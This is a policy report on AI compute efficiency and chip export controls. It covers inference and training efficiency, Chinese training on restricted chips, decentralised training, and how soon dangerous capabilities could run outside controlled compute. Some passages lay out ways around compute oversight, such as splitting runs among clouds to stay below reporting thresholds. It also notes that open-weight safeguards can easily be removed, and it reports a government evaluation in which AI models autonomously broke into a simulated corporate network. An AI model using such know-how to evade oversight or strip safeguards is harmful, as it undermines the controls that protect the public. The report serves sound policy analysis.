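Open-weight models have also been growing. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, about a year after Kimi K2. One copy of K3 needs five or six B300 chips. The best downloadable model therefore takes more hardware to run than it used to, even though any fixed level of ability takes less.

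### The attention cache

To write a new token, a Transformer compares it with the earlier ones. The program stores some numbers for each earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to repeat calculations. This attention cache, also called the KV cache (for "keys and values"), grows with the length of the text.

In long tasks, the cache can take more memory and reading time than the weights. Mistral Large 2, a dense model from 2024, stores about 360 KB per token. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs a 36 GB cache, which the chips must reread in full for each new token. Erdil calculates that once more than seven users have texts of that length, reading their caches takes longer than reading the weights. On H100s rented at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

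DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million-token text takes 0.9 GB instead of about 390 GB. Several savings multiply: the parts of a layer share one compact entry, the model merges neighbouring tokens into one entry, some layers reuse the entries of earlier layers, and the cache stores its numbers in 4 bits. For each new token, the model looks up only the 512 most relevant entries and the most recent stretch of text, so the arithmetic per token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

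DeepSeek reports that its own tests showed only marginal losses in quality from these changes. Most of the changes have to be built into the model during training, so someone with an older model can't simply add them. Small operators benefit a great deal when a developer publishes such a model. The 16 GB left over on the gaming card would hold about 44,000 tokens of cache at Mistral's rate, enough for one long task, and about 18 million at DeepSeek's, enough for about 400 tasks of that length.

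### Batching

Batching means writing tokens for several requests at the same time, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Reading takes the same time however many requests there are, while the arithmetic grows with each one. In Erdil's simplest model, with short texts and no experts, the two take equal time when the number of requests is

b = p × C ÷ (2 × B),

where p is the bytes per weight, C the chip's peak FLOP per second and B its memory bandwidth. For an H100 with 16-bit weights, b is about 300. The chip can answer 300 requests in about the same time as one, at a three-hundredth of the cost per token. In Erdil's more detailed model, which includes delays between chips, the most economical batches for five well-known models range from 58 to 247 requests.

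Batching doesn't reduce quality, but it needs a large and steady flow of requests. Mixture-of-experts models need even more requests, since different tokens use different experts. Kimi K2 uses about 3.2 percent of its weights for one token. If ten tokens choose their experts independently, the chips have to read about 28 percent of the experts, or 2.8 percent per token, which is only slightly less than for a single token. With 1,000 tokens, they read all the experts, and the share per token falls to 0.1 percent.

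Prices for running models therefore reflect a scale that few operators have. A person running one conversation on one card leaves nearly all of its arithmetic capacity unused. But someone who wants a hundred attempts at the same problem can run them as a batch and get much of the benefit of scale without any customers.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also gets more tokens out of each reading of the weights, but for a single user. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The program keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the large and small models gave that token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token.

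If each drafted token has an 80 percent chance of acceptance, a draft of five yields an average of (1 − 0.8^5) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass. The speedup is less than 3.4× because drafting takes time. Erdil's model predicts that Llama 3.1-405B would run about twice as fast at a slightly higher cost per token, while the smaller Llama 3 70B would run about 1.4 times as fast at the same cost.

*DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) describes a version that DeepSeek uses to serve its customers. Each user's answers came 57 to 85 percent faster than with the company's previous drafting method, at the same total output. The method works better on code than on open-ended conversation, because code is more predictable, and it works better when chips have spare capacity. On a busy server, checking tokens that the large model then rejects takes capacity from other users, so the system checks shorter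 drafts. With only one user, the checking uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. The method does not help anyone whose chips lack the memory to hold the model.

### Small models trained from large ones

The methods described so far let a developer run a given model on less hardware. A developer can also replace the model with a smaller one, usually distilled from stronger models. DeepSeek used more than 40 teacher models in the last stage of training V4.1-Flash, which has a third as many weights as V4-Pro, released earlier the same year. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 percent on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 62.7 percent for V4-Pro. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 90.9 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for V4-Pro. Distillation was only partly responsible for these results, because better data and a new design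 also contributed.

Small models mainly lose knowledge, since fewer weights can store fewer facts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 percent and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 56.3 percent. With tools such as web search, they scored 63.9 and 63.6 percent. Looking things up seems to have closed the gap, although a search may sometimes find the test's own answers. DeepSeek still reports a clear gap on scientific computer tasks that require expert knowledge, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where V4.1-Flash scored 31.2 percent and Opus 5 scored 51.8 percent. This matters for chip control because the most feared misuse, such as making a pathogen, requires a lot of specialist knowledge.

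DeepSeek's "Flash" model still needs a full server to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

### What a fixed score costs

Prices reflect the combined effect of these methods. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) collected the lowest token prices offered between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a test. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given test score had fallen among the models that offered the best value at the time.

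| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× a year (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

The brackets give 90 percent intervals. The software estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall in price. For science and mathematics, the price falls by roughly 5× to 10× a year.

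The other two columns separate better algorithms from other causes. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it, and price falls should come more from better technology than from thinner profits. Dividing the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware prices leaves about 3× for algorithms, which here include better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. This figure depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year before any adjustment for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had goals other than a low price for a given score on that test.

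Earlier estimates, based on the price per token, put the fall in price at 10× to 1,000× a year. The new figures are lower partly because recent models write far more tokens to reach an answer. Prices also fell unevenly, by 31× a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7× for the lowest.

A rate of 3× a year for running models is well below the central estimate of 10× for training them, though the ranges overlap. Part of the difference is probably real, because reasoning models move some of the work from training to use. Price is also an imperfect measure of the hardware an outsider needs, because it reflects a service that runs full batches of requests. Someone running a single copy has to pay for all the memory, however few tokens the model generates.

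While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. Both can happen at once. If computing gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more. Among the best-value models, about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question. Higher spending mattered less on the mathematics and software tests.

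### Better answers from longer computing

Inference scaling means spending more compute on each question to get a better answer. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a setting, from 1 to 100, that controls how much it reasons. During training, DeepSeek subtracted a penalty from the model's reward for every reasoning token, and the penalty shrank exponentially as the setting rose. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and took about 2.5 times as many tokens. Settings of 60 to 80 gave most of the improvement with less than half of the maximum number of tokens.

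Repeated attempts can go much further if there is a cheap way to recognise success. With a chance p of success on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it in 100 tries and a 99 percent chance in about 460. If each try takes 20,000 tokens, 460 tries take about a day on the gaming card from the first example, and less with batching. Repeated tries work for breaking into a computer, where an attack either succeeds or fails, but they work badly for designing a pathogen, because each test takes laboratory work.

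Inference scaling lets a group with few chips get better results from a model by having it reason for longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs less than a fifth of V4-Pro's memory, yet with a larger reasoning budget it gets comparable results on reasoning tasks. It still does worse on knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks that use tools. Quantised models also benefit from longer reasoning, though *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found that their results may get worse beyond a certain length.

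The same effect weakens legal thresholds based on training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length and tries repeatedly. The numbers are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds.

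Groups with many chips also gain from inference scaling, and they can take it much further. If the chance of success per try is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the gaming card needs over three months to reach the same odds, while 100 cards still need about a day. Most valuable work also consists of many tasks, each needing its own compute. Running 100,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once, each writing 100 tokens per second, takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second at two FLOP per active weight per token. That requires about 10,000 H100s at 20 percent utilisation.

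## Training on restricted or scattered chips

Chip controls can leave a developer with chips that exchange data slowly, or with small groups of chips in different places. These chips can still do the arithmetic for a large training run, but they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers have found ways to train with far less communication, which weakens controls that rely on slowing data exchange between chips or keeping them apart.

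### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

The US rules of October 2022 barred a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for Chinese customers. It does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 900.

DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 57 days. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, an eleventh of the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta reports for the comparable Llama 3.1-405B.

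Nearly all of that difference comes from the mixture-of-experts design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, which uses all its weights for every token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so V3 needed about a tenth of the arithmetic. Each H800 did roughly as much arithmetic per hour as each of Meta's H100s. DeepSeek's other engineering mostly kept the slow links from reducing that saving.

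A mixture-of-experts model uses those links heavily because its experts sit on different chips, and each token has to travel to the ones it uses. For each token, V3 picks eight of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses. Zhao and colleagues describe a setup with 32 experts on each of eight servers. Even on the H800, the links inside a server are about four times as fast as those between servers. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, it would have to cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The program sends the token once to each of those servers, and the faster internal links carry it to the right chips.

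DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits instead of 16, which halved the data for that step. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips process one part of a batch while sending data from another. The company avoided the common technique of splitting each matrix multiplication between chips because that requires very fast links. With these workarounds, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units moved data instead of training the model.

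DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that it deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Better software made up for the slow links but did not get the company more chips.

### What the 2.8 million hours leave out

At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Many people took it for the cost of matching the leading American developers, though DeepSeek had not claimed that.

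Those costs were probably far larger than the cost of the final run. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. They put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and operating costs at another $944 million. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and reportedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Its compressed attention cache alone took a team several months to develop. These are outside estimates, but even if they are several times too high, the final run used a small part of the company's resources.

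Many of the chips were also sold before the controls that might have stopped their sale. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions existed, and the H800 was legal to sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. A company with only 2,048 H800s could have repeated the final run from DeepSeek's instructions, but it would have had no spare chips for the experiments that made the run so cheap.

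### Training on Chinese chips

The H800 was still an Nvidia chip running Nvidia's software, and a developer that moves to Chinese chips loses both. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in mid-June that Chinese developers widely used domestic chips to run models, but that no top Chinese model was yet known to have been pretrained on them. Pretraining is harder than running a model because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks.

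Post-training came first. In early June, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's model with 1.6 trillion weights on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the weights, but someone else had already done the expensive pretraining.

On 30 June the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion weights. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete its full training on Chinese-made chips. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 chips and 35 trillion tokens of text. If LongCat-2.0 uses as many weights per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro,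 a model of the same size, its pretraining took about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it came close to the best American models of the time, scoring higher than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lower than Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

China Telecom followed in November with Xing4.1-Preview, a smaller model with 285 billion weights, of which it uses 17 billion per token. The company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) credits part of the result to the fast links in Huawei's "supernodes", which join many chips into one system. Huawei uses these links to make up for its slower chips, whereas Nvidia had weakened the H800's links but not its arithmetic.

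China Telecom also published a 32-page technical report that covers the model's design, its post-training and the methods for training on a cluster of 8,000 chips. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) compares the report to a construction drawing for others who want to build such clusters. Earlier announcements usually gave little more than a few test scores. If the methods work elsewhere, the next developer will not have to solve the same problems.

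Chinese developers still say that they have too few chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that when MiniMax released its M4 model on 6 December, its founder Yan Junjie gave it 50 out of 100 and called limited computing power the biggest constraint. Yan also said that a system redesign had raised M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months. That figure is the company's own, reported by a state newspaper, and nothing suggests that it applies to training as a whole. But even by Yan's account, the gain did not end the shortage.

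### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to split a training run across groups of chips is to give each group a full copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then average their changes so that all the copies are identical before the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that chips may exchange updates several times a second.

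Over an ordinary internet connection, this would take absurdly long. The time for one exchange is roughly

2 × number of weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed,

where the 2 accounts for sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, 32-bit changes and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A single exchange takes about eight days. Training needs some 235,000 of them, so the run would take 5,000 years.

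### Letting each site work alone

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own text for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. It then sends the total change in its weights. The program combines the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model and sends it back for the next round. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data, with only a small loss in quality in the original experiments.

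Developers can also shrink each exchange. Sending a change in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the data to an eighth. A program can send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round, or send one part of the model while the chips continue training. In Epoch AI's example, exchanging data 500 times less often reduces the 5,000 years to ten, and 4-bit changes reduce that to about 15 months. On a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the exchanges would take less than a month in total.

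Training with less communication takes some extra computation. While the sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre. That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, so the true loss could be much larger or smaller.

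Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Most of the work consists of having the model attempt problems, and a site can do that alone as long as it occasionally receives new weights. The attempts remain useful even if the model that produced them is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for decentralised training, post-trained a model with 32 billion weights, INTELLECT-2, using attempts from more than 800 machines. Later tests suggested that it was slightly worse than the model it started from. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that the cause may have been the reinforcement learning method rather than the decentralisation.

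### The largest runs so far

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In "distributed" training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites. In "decentralised" training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. No project had fully achieved decentralised training when they wrote.

Large companies already train models across several data centres. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. Their main reason is that enough electricity is hard to obtain in one place. The largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 are 5 gigawatts or more. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.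 This kind of training hardly affects chip control, since each site is still enormous and belongs to a known company.

The runs that pool chips over the internet are much smaller. The table compares the largest that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025 with some ordinary runs.

| Model | Developer | Weights (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 | 6 × 10^22 |
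| Protocol Model | Pluralis Research | 8 | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 | 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 |
| Covenant72B (still in training) | Covenant AI | 72 | 4 × 10^23 for each trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 405 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI estimated that these internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues found that the early decentralised models performed worse than others of the same size. They look better against models trained with the same amount of compute. INTELLECT-1, for example, performs about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from the same period. The early models' weak scores therefore seem to result mostly from short training and only slightly from the decentralised method.

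### How far it could grow

The compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates continued. The gap may be smaller than that implies, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times the upper end of Epoch AI's range for decentralised runs. At 20× a year, a decentralised project could reach that amount in under two years.

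Growth at that pace needs a matching supply of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak in 2020, it combined about 280,000 graphics cards and reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4.

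This comparison is generous. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are too different for the speed to carry over directly. Even at face value, the speed equals only that of about 6,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. If spreading the run over 10,000 sites made it six times less efficient, the result would be as good as that of a centralised run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used for V3.

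Epoch AI bases its upper estimate on Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of around a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, and people bought them because the network pays their owners. A decentralised AI project would have to offer similar returns while competing with companies that use their chips more efficiently. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The lower part of that range seems more plausible unless somebody finds a way to pay contributors.

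### What scattering cannot avoid

Memory limits the size of model that small sites can train with DiLoCo, because every site holds a full copy. Training also takes much more memory than running a model. In a common set-up, the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide training take about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 72 billion weights needs about 1.2 terabytes, or at least 15 H100s at each site, and one the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 130 H100s. Barnett therefore mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response.

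A developer can get around this by splitting the model itself between sites. The sites must then exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation, which normally requires fast links. Pluralis compressed those results by up to 100 times and trained its 8-billion-weight model this way. Larger models should suffer less from slow connections, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between them but quadruples the arithmetic. When Epoch AI reviewed the field, nobody had demonstrated this method over the internet with a model near the size of a frontier model.

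A network of volunteers also has to handle machines of different speeds, contributors who leave without warning and others who send false results. Epoch AI regards these as solvable engineering problems. Solving them could make the network harder for governments to stop, because a network that keeps running when any member drops out has no operator whom a court could order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues also worry that a developer might split a run among several cloud companies so that each company's share is too small to report. They think low-communication methods make this much more feasible but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

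Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the total computation or electricity it needs. 3,200 H100s draw about 4 megawatts before cooling, whether or not they share a building. If a developer splits them evenly among ten sites, they can do about 10^25 FLOP in three months. Because training across sites is less efficient, the run is equivalent to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP at a single location, which is still six times what one of the sites could do alone. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, one site could match the ten-site run about ten months later.

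## How soon dangerous capabilities could run outside controlled compute

A group without access to controlled compute can get a dangerous AI model by training an equivalent of an existing model on chips that no government is watching, or by running weights that another developer has released or lost. If the group has only a few chips, it will probably have to wait years for efficiency gains to make the training possible, but suitable weights usually appear in less than a year.

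### Training an equivalent model

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. At 40 percent utilisation, they do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. To reproduce a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, their owner needs methods that cut the compute by a factor of 500. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

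ln(C/F) ÷ ln g,

where C is the compute the first developer used and F is what the group's chips can do in a year. The table uses the slow, central and fast estimates of how quickly the training compute for an existing capability is falling.

| H100s | FLOP in a year | Saving needed | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× | Wait at 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 7,900× | 8.2 years | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |
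| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 500× | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 320 | 4 × 10^24 | 25× | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 3,200 | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5× | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |

Each wait begins when the first developer finishes training, so for capabilities that exist today, part of it has already passed. If the original model took 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^26, every wait grows by 2.1 years at the slow rate, one year at the central rate and 0.8 years at the fast rate.

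Training for a full year on sixteen H100s would then bring the total to 3.7 years at the central rate. The group could finish slightly sooner by starting later and training for less time, because it could use better methods developed in the meantime. The total is shortest when training lasts 1/ln g years. At the central rate, that is about five months, and the model is ready 3.5 years after the original. At the slow and fast rates, the shortest totals are 6.6 and 2.8 years.

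Better chips would also shorten the waits in the table. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, a group whose budget stays at today's price of sixteen H100s would wait just over four years, 2.3 years and 1.8 years. A government could remove this advantage by limiting a group's total computing speed instead of its number of chips.

The single-chip row is optimistic, because one H100 has enough memory to train a model with at most five billion weights by ordinary methods. A model that small might not hold enough specialist knowledge for the most feared kinds of misuse. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for up to 80 billion weights, a much looser limit.

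### What could lengthen or shorten the wait

The table assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute on sixteen chips as on 30,000. If the gain instead grows with compute to the power 0.4, as in the earlier example of a steeper scaling line, a run 500 times smaller gets only a twelfth of the gain. This would delay the group by about 13 months at the central rate. Secrecy would delay it further, since the group can only use methods that have leaked or that it finds itself.

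However, few groups would train a model from scratch. With 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a group could train a downloaded model with 32 billion weights on another trillion tokens, including some answers from a stronger model (distillation). The faster rates in the table already reflect some distillation, so adding its full effect would count part of it twice and overstate the danger.

AI-run research could matter more. If it doubled the central rate of software progress, the time until sixteen chips are enough would fall from 2.7 years to 1.4, provided new methods still spread as quickly as they do now.

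A comparison of two recent models suggests that the central rate of 10× a year is not too high. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the central rate, the compute should have fallen about threefold in that time, but by these estimates it fell about elevenfold. This is only one pair of models, and Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

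The same data give a firmer estimate of how much compute a small group would still need. Eight leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Over those months the best score among them rose from 142 to 148, with little increase in compute. Training Kimi K2.5 on sixteen H100s would still take 29 years. About 1,800 H100s could do it in three months, and a company or a state could obtain that many, but the operation would be hard to hide.

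### Waiting for someone else's weights

The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's website or programming interface. From January 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found similar lags on tests of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. In the previous generation, open-weight developers had needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each generation.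 But there have been only three generations, and the result depends on which closed model marks the start of each.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is wider on tests with private questions. A comparison across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 measured how long after the first closed model reached each score the first open-weight model matched it. The lag was about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. It had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since, contrary to the trend that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

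The difference probably arises because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. But two problems with private tests would make the gap between open and closed models look larger than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which serve a slightly faulty version. A few closed developers have also had access to tests that were supposed to be private.

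Daily use seems to support the wider gap. Cloutier and colleagues write that they still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their work, even though Kimi K3 may outscore it on their own tests. They attribute this partly to better products built around Fable and partly to the limits of benchmarks. A government should probably expect a released model to match today's best closed models in four to ten months, and sooner for skills that are easy to test.

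A leading model's weights could also get out without a release. If someone stole them, the lag would be zero, however far behind open-weight models were.

### What it takes to run them

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot AI's newest open-weight model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. K3 takes up 1,400 GB, slightly more than the 1,280 GB of memory on sixteen H100s, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits easily. So although sixteen H100s would need 29 years to train Kimi K2.5, they can already run one of the leading open-weight models of 2026.

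People with a single gaming card have to wait longer for frontier capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a card such as the RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 eight months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real tasks may be longer.

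The lag seems to have stayed in that range into 2026. In February, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose 35 billion weights would take 17.5 GB at 4 bits each. Epoch AI gives it a score of 145, with an interval of 141 to 151. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 and came out in April 2025, ten months earlier.

Anyone who downloads a model also gets it without most of its safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that safeguards barely hindered its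 evaluations of recent open-weight models.

### Fraud and disinformation

Some harmful uses need so little compute that chip controls never covered them. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimates the hardware needed for campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri, a researcher at the US policy institute RAND, based the size of each campaign on historical cases, such as a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages about Brexit. Puri broke these cases down into pieces of text, images and audio, then measured the compute that models with fewer than 30 billion weights would use to produce the same material, varying uncertain inputs such as post length.

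Ten Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, were enough to run every campaign, even at the upper estimate of the compute it needed. Together they have roughly the peak speed of one H100, and Puri found them for sale second-hand for a few thousand dollars. US export controls do not cover the V100. Ordinary research and business uses that Puri measured in the same way, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls, took more compute than any campaign. A chip limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate work.

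Puri also found, using the scores of more than 5,000 open models, that the model size needed to average 35 percent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. This result describes weak models, since even the best scored only 52 percent. Model size also indicates the memory needed to run a model, not the compute needed to train it, because a developer can make up for a smaller size by training for longer.

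The argument is weakest on whether such small models would succeed, which Puri concedes nobody has fully proved. Two experiments offer some support. In one, models with as few as seven billion weights were more persuasive about politics than people were. In the other, people spotted deepfake faces only about 60 percent of the time. But the evidence on phishing comes from Claude 3.5, a much larger closed model. Puri infers that small open models could do as well because several have since overtaken it in a public ranking based on users' votes.

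Puri also answers the objection that chip controls would at least keep such campaigns small. Puri argues that harm does not always depend on scale, since the Brexit network was modest in size and people think it influenced a major vote. That influence is hard to establish. The network's operators also managed without modern language models, so generating the messages cannot have been the main obstacle. Cheap AI makes such campaigns cheaper and more convincing, but the estimates do not show how much it increases the harm. Puri accepts that chip controls would help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

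### Cyber attack

Hacking is the dangerous skill with the best public measurements. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no planted way in. The models found their own routes without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

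Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

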